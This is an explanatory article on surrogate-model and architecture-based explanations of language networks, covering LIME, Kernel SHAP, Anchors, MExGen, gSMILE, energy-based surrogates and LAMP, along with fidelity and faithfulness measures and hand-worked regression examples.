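# Surrogate-model explanations of deep language networks and their combination with architecture-based explanations

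## What is a surrogate explanation, and what is an architecture-based one?

A deep language network passes a text through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers it has learned from examples, and returns an answer. One common use is sorting film reviews into positive and negative. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of an imagined network that labels the sentence "we never feel anything for these characters" negative with a probability of 0.95. The network returns only the label and the probability, so a reader who wants a reason must get it another way. A surrogate explanation comes from fitting a second, much simpler model to the network's outputs and reading that model instead of the network. An architecture-based explanation comes from building the network with a readable part, such as a layer that scores each word for relevance,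 and reading that part. Researchers also combine the two, for example by fitting a surrogate to a network that already has a readable part.

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the seven words in the review sentence can count as one token. The network then returns a class probability for each label, a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities for all labels add up to 1, so 0.95 for negative leaves 0.05 for positive. The network can be confident and wrong. In another example from Madsen and colleagues, it gives negative a probability of only 0.18 for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", whose correct label is negative. Anyone trying to fix the network would especially want to know the reason for that answer.

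Engineers call such a network a black box. Sometimes outsiders can't see inside it, because the owner sells access and keeps the learned numbers private. Often anyone can open the file that stores those numbers, but there are millions or billions of them, with no stated meaning. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) classify explanation methods by the access they use. A black-box method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method can also use its internal values.

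### Surrogates and where they came from

A surrogate usually needs only black-box access. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the procedure: collect inputs, record what the network returns for them, train an interpretable model on those pairs, and then interpret the parts of that model. The training target is what matters here. An ordinary classifier learns from the true labels, whereas a surrogate learns from the network's answers, mistakes included. If the network calls the suspense drama positive, a good surrogate calls it positive too. (Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. People often use it just to get a smaller, faster model that nobody intends to read.)

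The simple model is usually a linear model, a rule or a decision tree. A linear model gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so each weight is an attribution, a score for how much that word contributed. A rule has the form "if the text contains *never* and *feel*, answer negative". A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. All three stop being readable when they grow, and Molnar and colleagues give linear models with hundreds of features and deep trees as examples. A surrogate therefore has to be small, which limits how much of the network's behaviour it can copy.

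The idea is older than modern language networks. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules from trained networks in a form that a domain expert could follow. Thrun extracted if-then rules from trained networks in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed work of this kind in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*.

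Many of the early methods required a particular kind of network or training. Craven and Shavlik dropped that requirement in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree by querying the network. It generates extra inputs where training data are scarce, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question in the tree. They capped the trees at 15 questions, and the finished trees averaged between 9 and 12 on each task. On four tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. This agreement is different from accuracy. On a task about DNA sequences called promoters, the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of cases and with the true class on 87.6%. None of the four tasks involved language, and the largest had 64 input features, whereas a text classifier may have to handle tens of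 thousands of different words.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a method that approximates any classifier only near one input, using altered copies of that input. To judge a network as a whole, they proposed looking at a selection of these local explanations.

### Local or global, post-hoc or self-explaining

TREPAN and LIME sit on opposite sides of the first distinction that surveys of the field use. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the network's behaviour in general. The second distinction is about when the explanation arises. A post-hoc explanation takes extra work after the network has answered. A self-explaining network produces its explanation along with the answer. (The names vary: Lyu and colleagues write "built-in" for the self-explaining kind, and Madsen and colleagues write "intrinsic".)

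Linear models, rules and trees can be self-explaining models or post-hoc surrogates, depending on what they are trained to predict. A small tree trained on the true labels is a global, self-explaining model, but the same kind of tree trained on a network's answers is a post-hoc surrogate. That surrogate is local or global depending on which texts are used to fit it.

Attention is the most common readable component in language networks. For each text, an attention layer computes a weight for every token and uses the weights to mix the tokens' internal representations, so the weights provide a local, self-explaining account. But earlier layers have already blended the tokens, so a high weight at the position of "never" applies to a mixture of tokens rather than to that word alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, suggest this as a likely reason why attention weights often fail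 as explanations.

A prototype network compares the input with stored representative examples and computes its answer from the similarities. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) illustrates this with a hotel review. The sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a "cleanliness" prototype, which has a weight of 0.95 for the positive class, so the network adds their product, 0.87, to the positive score. The similarities explain the result for this particular review, and the same prototypes and weights apply to every review.

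A rationale is a part of the text selected as the basis of the prediction. In one design, which DeYoung and colleagues take from Lei and others (2016), one module picks words and a second module predicts from those words alone. This gives a local explanation that shows with certainty which words the second module used, but not why the first module picked them.

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass. A film-review network might first score acting, plot and pacing, then compute the label from those three scores. The scores explain the label for a single review. If the last step is a simple weighted sum, its weights also explain how the network turns scores into labels in general, but not how it derives the scores from the text.

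Several of these designs place a readable part inside an otherwise opaque network. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes self-explaining models, which generate local explanations, from directly interpretable ones, such as a small decision tree, which a person can read from top to bottom. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc explanation.

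### How one survey sorted the field

In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) applied both distinctions to 50 papers from seven years of the main language processing conferences. They also sorted the papers by technique, placing each only in its main category.

| Technique | Local post-hoc | Local self-explaining | Global post-hoc | Global self-explaining | Total |
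|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance (scores for words or other features) | 5 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 29 |
| Surrogate model | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Induction of rules, trees or programs | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Similar examples | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Provenance (steps of the derivation) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 35 | 3 | 1 | 50 |

The three surrogates in the self-explaining column seem out of place, since a surrogate sounds post-hoc by definition. They are there partly because the word is used loosely. One of the three, by Rajani and others, trains a language model on explanations that people wrote, which is quite different from fitting a model to a network's own answers. But the categories also overlap. Danilevsky and colleagues describe "explainability-aware" architectures, whose components a person can recognise as steps towards a solution, and note that such an architecture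 can itself serve as a surrogate. The prototype network of Wei and colleagues is an example, because they train it to reproduce the answers of larger language models. Conversely, Madsen and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods often work on intrinsically interpretable models as well.

The survey also warns that a surrogate and the original model "may have completely different mechanisms" for reaching their predictions. Few of the 50 papers could have settled this concern, since 32 evaluated their explanations informally or had no standard evaluation.

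### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Three different properties can make an explanation look good. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on stated inputs. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes what actually drives the network's prediction. Plausibility is whether the explanation looks right to people.

Suppose the network labels the review sentence negative because of the word "characters", which appeared mostly in bad reviews during training, but a surrogate puts all its weight on "never". The surrogate's explanation is plausible, because most readers would accept it, but unfaithful, because "never" did not affect the label. Its fidelity can still be perfect if every text in the comparison contains both words or neither. An explanation that highlighted "characters" would be faithful, but most readers would find it odd.

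Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how faithfulness differs from plausibility. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Copying the reasons people give for their own judgement would produce a perfectly plausible explanation with no information about the network. An explanation may therefore look strange either because it is wrong or because the network really does work in a strange way. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanation quality. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

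The literature does not use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" consistently, and Lyu and colleagues list them as names for the same thing. The narrower sense of fidelity, agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the network's, goes back at least to Craven and Shavlik. It is worth keeping because one can count how often the outputs agree. When an explanation is not a model, it has no outputs to compare, but a person can try to predict the network's answer from the input and the explanation. Simulatability is how well people do this.

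### The measures

Two measures of fidelity are common. The agreement rate is the share of texts on which surrogate and network return the same label. It can flatter a poor surrogate: if the network calls 90% of the texts positive, a surrogate that always answers "positive" agrees with it 90% of the time. R-squared compares the probabilities instead. With $f_i$ for the network's output on text $i$, $g_i$ for the surrogate's output and $\bar{f}$ for the network's average output,

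$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2}.$$

R-squared is 1 for a surrogate that copies the network perfectly and 0 for one that always returns the network's average. Suppose the network's probabilities for negative on four texts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the surrogate returns 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The labels agree on all four texts, so the agreement rate is 100%, but R-squared is only 0.5.

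The usual measures of faithfulness delete words and rerun the network. An altered copy of a text is a perturbation, and a mask records with ones and zeros which words it keeps. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the network's probability for its original label $j$ on text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

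Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of label $j$ after deleting the highlighted words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and lower is better, despite the name. The label $j$ stays fixed even if the network changes its answer. Suppose an explanation highlights "never feel anything" in the review sentence. Deleting those words leaves "we for these characters", with the mask 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If the probability of negative falls from 0.95 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If the highlighted words alone give a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05.

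When an explanation scores every word, a deletion test needs a cut-off to determine which words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, including the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In their results on film reviews, plausibility and measured faithfulness favoured different explanations of the same network. Attention weights gave the ranking closest to what human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME scored highest on comprehensiveness, the measure of faithfulness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

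The decision-flip fraction is the fraction of a text that must be removed before the label changes, with words (or sentences) removed in order of importance, most important first. If the review sentence turns positive after four of its seven words are removed, the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. Lower is better, and Wei and colleagues assign a 1 when the label never flips. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) credits the measure to Serrano and Smith in 2019. The similarly named "decision flip ratio" in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) is the share of texts whose label flips after a fixed number of words are removed, so higher is better. The two older names, "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", are also used inconsistently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses them for scores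 based on whether the label changes, with no probabilities involved.

With any of the deletion measures, a network may lose confidence in an ungrammatical fragment such as "We for these characters" simply because its training data contained nothing similar. Lyu and colleagues raise this objection and two others. Deletion tests assume that words contribute independently, which is not true of "never feel". They also judge all other explanations against one type, those produced by perturbing the input. LIME's explanations are of that type, so its lead over attention on comprehensiveness may be partly due to the test.

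## How is a simple model fitted to one output of a language model?

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs that a network gives for thousands of altered copies of one text. Kernel SHAP runs the same regression but weights the copies differently, and Anchors replaces the linear model with a rule. All three methods need a label or a number to fit. Networks that write free text return neither, so methods for such networks must first convert changes in their output wording into a number.

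### LIME step by step

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the public LIME code does with a text. For the seven-word review sentence "we never feel anything for these characters", the steps are:

1. Draw a number from 1 to 7, all equally likely. This is how many words to delete.
2. Pick that many words at random, delete them, and record the result as a mask.
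3. Run the network on the remaining words and record its probability for the class of interest.
4. Give the perturbation a weight, which is larger when fewer words are missing.
5. After 5,000 perturbations (the default), fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the probabilities from the masks.
6. Report the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The mask has one entry for each distinct word. If "good" occurs ten times in a review, LIME deletes all ten together, and the word gets a single coefficient.

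The weight depends on the cosine distance between the perturbation's mask and the original's mask, which is all ones. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. When $s$ of $d$ distinct words are missing, it comes to $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$, so the weight of perturbation $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls as words disappear. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the code multiplies the distance by 100. Deleting "never feel anything" from the review sentence leaves four of seven words, which gives a distance of 0.24 and a weight of 0.62. Deleting one word gives a weight of 0.96, and deleting six gives 0.05. Only the number of missing words counts. A copy without "never" therefore gets the same weight as a copy without "for", although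 it is much further from the original in meaning. (The formula in *Why Should I Trust You?* has no 2 in the denominator, so bandwidths from the two papers are on different scales.)

Let $y_i$ be the network's probability for perturbation $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be the entry for word $j$ in its mask. LIME chooses the intercept $\beta_0$ and the word coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

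The left part is the weighted squared error, and the right part is the ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients and has a default strength of $\lambda = 1$. With 5,000 perturbations and a text of a few dozen distinct words, the error term adds up thousands of errors, while the penalty adds up only a few dozen coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore treat the penalty as zero in their analysis.

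A long review would still produce hundreds of coefficients, too many to read easily. *Why Should I Trust You?* therefore first selects a fixed number of words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. It then fits an ordinary regression to the selected words. The paper's general aim is to minimize the sum of the surrogate's mismatch with the network and a measure of the surrogate's complexity. This aim also allows other surrogates, such as short decision trees, but the experiments use linear models.

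In one of those experiments, LIME helped reveal that a classifier was using irrelevant words. The classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which has anything to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older type of model. The procedure would be the same for a deep network, but the running time would change. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 perturbations took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a deep image network took about ten minutes.

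### A worked example: "not bad"

A two-word text is short enough to do the whole regression by hand. Suppose a network returns these probabilities of a positive review for "not bad" and its three possible perturbations. The last two columns come from a linear fit that weights all four texts equally and has no penalty.

| Text | Mask (not, bad) | Network | Linear fit | Network minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
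| "not bad" | 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.525 | +0.175 |
| "not" | 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.575 | −0.175 |
| "bad" | 0, 1 | 0.10 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| (empty) | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.325 | +0.175 |

With equal weights, the coefficient of a word is the average change in the output when that word is added. Adding "not" to "bad" raises the probability by 0.6, and adding "not" to the empty text lowers the probability by 0.1, so the coefficient of "not" is +0.25. Adding "bad" to "not" raises the probability by 0.3, and adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the probability by 0.4, so the coefficient of "bad" is −0.05. The intercept is 0.325.

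Every prediction is off by 0.175. The squared errors add up to 0.1225, and the squared deviations of the network's outputs from their average of 0.425 add up to 0.1875. R-squared is therefore $1 - 0.1225/0.1875$, or about 0.35. More samples would not help, because two words allow only four masks and the regression already includes all of them.

The whole error comes from the way the two words combine. One formula reproduces the network exactly:

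$$f = 0.5 - 0.1\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.4\,z_{\text{bad}} + 0.7\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{bad}}.$$

The last term is the interaction, an effect of 0.7 that occurs only when both words are present. A linear model has no such term. Least squares partly compensates by adding half of the 0.7 to each word's coefficient, which changes −0.1 to +0.25 and −0.4 to −0.05, and by subtracting a quarter of it from the intercept. The fit would be exact without the interaction, but with it every text has an error of 0.175, a quarter of the interaction.

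"Not" and "bad" each lower the probability on their own, and "bad" lowers it by a lot. A reader who saw only the coefficients would conclude that "not" is a positive word for this network and that "bad" hardly matters.

The weights also affect the coefficients. Suppose the regression uses the same four texts once each, still without a penalty, but with LIME's default weights. The original gets a weight of 1, each single word gets 0.50, and the empty text gets 0.0003. The empty text then has almost no effect on the regression, which fits the other three almost exactly. The coefficients become +0.60 for "not" and +0.30 for "bad", so the sign for "bad" changes. The fit also predicts a probability of −0.20 for the empty text, which is impossible.

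Both regressions are correct. The effect of "bad" is +0.30 next to "not" and −0.40 on its own, and the weights determine how the regression combines these two effects into one coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar case in practice, where the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

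*Why Should I Trust You?* notes that a network may be so non-linear near a text that no linear explanation is faithful. It suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing the result to the user. An R-squared of 0.35 next to the "not bad" coefficients would at least warn the user that the explanation may not be faithful.

### What the coefficients settle on

LIME draws perturbations at random, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge to a fixed vector as the number of perturbations grows. This vector depends on the network, the text and settings such as the bandwidth. Their analysis leaves out LIME's step of selecting a few words.

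The theorem also gives a number of perturbations that is enough to get within a chosen distance of the fixed vector. That number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth the exponential factor alone is $e^{160}$, or roughly 10 followed by 68 zeros, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a run with 5,000 perturbations. Mardaoui and Garreau note themselves that the requirement becomes unreasonable for long texts or small bandwidths. The evidence for ordinary runs is experimental. In their tests on simple models, 100 default runs gave coefficients close to the predicted values. (How much explanations of real networks vary from run to run belongs with the ways in which a local surrogate can go wrong.)

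Their formula for the fixed vector shows that explanations are linear in the model explained. If one model is the sum of two others, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, because each coefficient is a weighted sum of the model's outputs when the masks and weights are held fixed. This helps with a random forest, whose output is an average over trees, because one can study the explanation of a single tree first. It helps less inside a deep network, where each layer transforms the previous layer's result instead of adding to it.

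Mardaoui and Garreau also worked out what LIME returns for models simple enough that everyone knows the right answer. One kind is a linear model that reads a text as TF-IDF values. TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency, and it scores a word highly if the word is frequent in this text and rare in the collection as a whole. For a word that occurs $m_j$ times in the text and in $N_j$ of the collection's $N$ documents, the value before scaling is

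$$m_j\left(\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1\right).$$

In a collection of 1,000 reviews, one occurrence of a word has a value of 1 if the word appears in every review and about 5.6 if it appears in nine. The last step divides all the values by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1.

For such a model, the LIME coefficient of a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's own weight for the word and the word's TF-IDF value in the text. The multiplier is above 1 because deleting other words reduces the common factor, which raises the values of the remaining words. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, which gives all perturbations nearly equal weight, and a text in which no single word dominates. The formula still matched 100 runs at the default bandwidth on a text with 29 distinct words.

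The other simple models are small decision trees that check for particular words. One such tree returns 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" are both present, and 0 otherwise. On a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave those three words large coefficients and the rest coefficients near zero.

This is desirable, but the same formulas show that LIME loses information about interactions. If a model returns 1 only when two particular words are both present, and 0 otherwise, each word gets a coefficient of about 0.5 for a long text and a large bandwidth. A model that adds 0.5 for each word gets practically the same explanation, although it returns 0.5 instead of 0 when only one of the words is present.

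### Kernel SHAP: other weights and fixed endpoints

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) started from three properties that attributions should have, rather than choosing a weighting that seemed reasonable. Local accuracy means that the attributions plus a base value add up exactly to the network's output for the original text. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a network changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's attribution must not fall.

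Only one set of attributions has all these properties, the Shapley values, which were invented in cooperative game theory to divide a payout among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added to the text, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time. "Not bad" has two such orders. If "not" is added first, it changes the output from 0.5 to 0.4, and if it is added second, from 0.1 to 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average of −0.1 and +0.6, which is +0.25. For "bad", the average of −0.4 and +0.3 is −0.05.

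Lundberg and Lee then proved that a weighted linear regression on masks gives the same values. The regression has no penalty, and a mask that keeps $k$ of $M$ words gets the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

They called the method Kernel SHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) also derives it as a squared-error fit of a linear model to masked inputs, weighted by this formula.

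The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty text, so the surrogate must match the network exactly on both. In the example, the intercept must be 0.5 and the two coefficients must add up to 0.2. Of the pairs with that sum, +0.25 and −0.05 give the smallest squared error on the single words, as before.

The surrogate now matches the network exactly on "not bad" and the empty text. But it predicts 0.75 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", both 0.35 too high. Forcing the exact matches has doubled the error on these two texts. Over the four texts with equal weight, R-squared is about −0.31, which is worse than always predicting the network's average output. So a surrogate can fit other texts badly even when its attributions add up exactly to the network's output.

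The coefficients agree with those of the equal-weight fit only because the text has two words. In a three-word text, a given word can be added to four contexts, and the equal-weight regression gives each context a weight of one quarter. The Shapley value gives a weight of one third to the context with neither of the other words, one third to the context with both, and one sixth to each context with just one.

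In longer texts the two methods also give the most weight to different perturbations. For the seven-word review sentence, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.143 to a mask that keeps or deletes only one word, but 0.014 to a mask that keeps three or four. LIME's weights fall steadily as the mask deletes more words. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the two weightings and finds that the choice of weighting substantially changes how the attributions divide non-linear effects among the features.

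The exact regression runs the network once for every possible mask. This takes 128 runs for seven words and more than a million for twenty, so practical versions use a sample of the masks.

### Anchors: a rule with a precision guarantee

A rule can contain "not" and "bad" together, so it can capture their interaction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used this kind of case to argue for rules in *Anchors*. They trained a recurrent neural network to classify reviews, and LIME gave "not" a positive weight for the sentence "This movie is not bad". That weight doesn't show how "not" affects the prediction in sentences with "not good", and the LIME explanation includes no warning of this. Their rule for the same prediction is that if "not" and "bad" are both in the sentence, the network predicts positive.

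They call such a rule an anchor if the network's label almost always stays the same as long as the rule holds. The precision of a rule $A$ for a text $x$ is the share of perturbations satisfying the rule that get the same label as $x$:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\right].$$

Here $D(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of perturbations that contain the words in the rule. By default, a rule must have a precision of at least 0.95. Since the algorithm estimates precision from a sample, it accepts a rule only when the estimate meets this requirement with 95% confidence.

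The four texts from the example show why the rule needs both words. If the network classifies a text as positive when its output is above 0.5, only one of the two texts containing "not" is positive, so the rule "contains *not*" has a precision of 50%. The rule "contains *bad*" has the same precision. The rule with both words has a precision of 100%, but it applies to only one text in four, a share that Ribeiro and colleagues call the coverage.

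The actual method replaces words instead of deleting them. It picks random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, so the perturbed texts are as long as the original and read like sentences. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates and uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the requirement.

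The 95% guarantee applies only to the kind of text that the method generates. Replacing words in a five-word sentence will never produce "not bad compared with the book, but still dull", so the guarantee doesn't apply to that review. Coverage can also be very small. If the network gives its top two labels nearly equal scores, almost any change flips the label, and the rule has to list most of the input.

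Ribeiro and colleagues measured both properties on three tabular data sets (incomes, re-arrests and loans) with three classifiers each. When an anchor applied to a new case, its prediction was right 93% to almost 100% of the time. LIME's linear explanations, applied to every new case, were right 66% to 81% of the time. However, an average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases.

### When the output is text

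A summary or a chatbot's answer has no class probability. Ribeiro and colleagues faced the same problem with a translation network, so they explained a yes-or-no property of its output instead. For "This is the question we must address", they asked why the Portuguese translation contained "Esta", the feminine form of "this". The anchor was "This", "is" and "question", which makes sense because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine. This method explains one chosen word at a time.

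Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, wanted to explain a whole output. Their method, MExGen, uses what they call a scalarizer, a function that turns an output text into a number. If the network reveals its token probabilities, the number can be the average log probability of the original output given the altered input:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\left(y^{o}_{t}\mid y^{o}_{<t},\,x\right).$$

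Here $y^{o}$ is the original output, with $\ell$ tokens, and $x$ is the altered input. Suppose a model summarizes an article in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Deleting one sentence from the article lowers the first token's probability to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The average log probability falls from −0.34 to −0.88, so MExGen's simplest variant, which removes one unit at a time, would give that sentence a score of 0.54.

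Many commercial services return only text. For these, MExGen has the network generate a new output for each altered input and measures how similar that output is to the original. One scalarizer compares vectors representing the two texts' meanings. Another uses a separate model to estimate whether the original output implies the new one, so the result depends partly on how that model measures similarity.

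Inputs for these tasks can be long, and every perturbation requires a full run of a large model. MExGen divides the input into sentences, phrases and words with a grammatical parser. It scores the sentences first, then splits only a few of them, such as the highest-scoring ones, into smaller units and repeats the process. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a paper from June 2026, uses MExGen to explain the answers that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters give to questions about a passage. It scores the sentences of the passage, then the words of the top-ranked sentence.

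The version of MExGen based on LIME also limits the number of perturbations. It might use ten times as many perturbations as units, so an article with 40 sentences would need 400 runs instead of thousands. It changes only a few units at once, which keeps the altered inputs close to the original.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarizing news and answering questions about short passages, using three models with between 306 million and 20 billion parameters. They compared it with two existing tools, PartitionSHAP and a LIME variant from the Captum software library, and allowed these at least as many runs of the model. MExGen more often gave its highest scores to the parts of the input that changed the output most when altered. The Captum variant received the same sentences and phrases as MExGen, so a worse division of the text can't explain its poorer result. Some text-only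 scalarizers produced nearly the same explanations as log probabilities, which is encouraging for explaining models whose probabilities are unavailable, although the similarity depended on the model and the task.

#### gSMILE

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, keep single words as units. They remove or replace words in a prompt and collect the new outputs. For each output, they compute the Wasserstein distance from the original output, which is the smallest total movement that turns the word vectors of one text into those of the other. A weighted linear regression predicts this distance from the mask. Perturbed prompts closer in meaning to the original get more weight, so the weight depends on which words are missing, not just on how many as in LIME.

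Because a distance has no direction, the scores can show that a word in the prompt strongly affects the answer, but not whether it makes the answer longer, friendlier or more accurate. Dehghani and colleagues also drop perturbations whose effect on the output could be due to chance. This removes noise, but it also discards evidence that some words don't matter.

For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and 32 perturbations, the weighted R-squared was between 0.70 and 0.71 for three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. This is good for a linear fit, but it comes from a single six-word prompt. The regression also estimates seven numbers from only 32 data points, so it can fit some of the noise. Correcting for this lowers R-squared to between 0.62 and 0.64. The published figures are probably optimistic, because 32 gave the highest R-squared for all three models among the sample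 sizes tested.

#### An energy-based surrogate for sentences

The methods described so far fit a new surrogate for every output. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a surrogate once and reuse it across outputs. It takes a prompt and a response, both split into sentences, and returns a number called an energy, which is low when the two belong together.

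The surrogate is trained on real pairs, each made up of a prompt and the target network's response, mixed with false pairs. Some false pairs contain a response from a person or another model, so that the surrogate learns the target network's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of a response to a different prompt, so that it learns which sentences go together.

A second, smaller network, the interpreter, then learns to mark the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the response. Let $y_T$ be the chosen sentence, $\tilde{x}$ the marked part of the prompt $x$, $\hat{m}$ the list of marks and $E$ the energy. The interpreter's training minimizes

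$$E(\tilde{x},y_T)-E(x-\tilde{x},\,y_T)+\lambda\lVert \hat{m}\rVert_1 .$$

The marked sentences should fit the chosen sentence well and the unmarked ones badly, and the last term keeps the number of marked sentences small. The energy model is itself a deep network, so a person can read the list of marked sentences but can't read the model as they would a linear one.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on short biographies that language models had written from lists of facts. They gave the target network only the marked facts and used a separate model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the new text supported the original sentence. Then they repeated this with only the unmarked facts and subtracted the second score from the first. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the difference was 0.108 with their method, 0.131 with a sentence-level version of LIME and −0.244 with randomly chosen sentences.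 For Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), it was 0.228 with their method and 0.250 with LIME.

LIME did slightly better than the trained surrogate on this measure, and much better when the score was similarity of meaning (0.301 against 0.023 for Llama). However, LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt, while the surrogate and interpreter needed 20,000 queries for training and none afterwards, so they use fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. LIME looks like the better choice for someone who wants to understand one important answer.

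#### LAMP: factors that the model lists itself

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, return to classification but do not alter the text. They prompt a language model for a label, a probability, the factors behind its decision and a weight for each factor. For a film review, the factors might be acting, plot and humour. They condense the factors to five, then make small random changes to the weights and send them back with the same text and factors. The model gives a new probability. They repeat this many times and fit a linear model to the weights and probabilities.

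Chen and colleagues compare this to questioning 50 clones of a home-buyer, each of whom cares slightly more or less about the price or the garden. A large coefficient means the reported probability changes when that factor's weight changes. If the new weights did not affect the reported probability, every coefficient would be close to zero.

Chen and colleagues tried this with four commercial models on film reviews, prompts that only look harmful, and hate speech. R-squared ranged from 0.16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on hate speech to 0.42 for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, so the linear model left more than half of the variation unexplained in every case. They attribute this partly to confident answers, because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves, whatever the weights. The fits were better for probabilities in the middle of the range.

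In a further test, they had a language model rewrite each text to reflect changed factor weights, for example by turning "thoroughly uninteresting" into "somewhat engaging". The target model then reported a probability and factor weights for the new text, and the existing surrogate predicted the probability from those weights. For the GPT, Gemini and Mistral models, the surrogate's predictions were closer to the reported probability than a constant guess of 0.5 was.

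This is evidence that the models' reports are consistent with each other, but it is weaker evidence about how the text leads to the label, because the surrogate takes as input only the weights that the model reports, not the text. Chen and colleagues state that they are studying consistency and that the linear model should not be used to explain the underlying mechanism.

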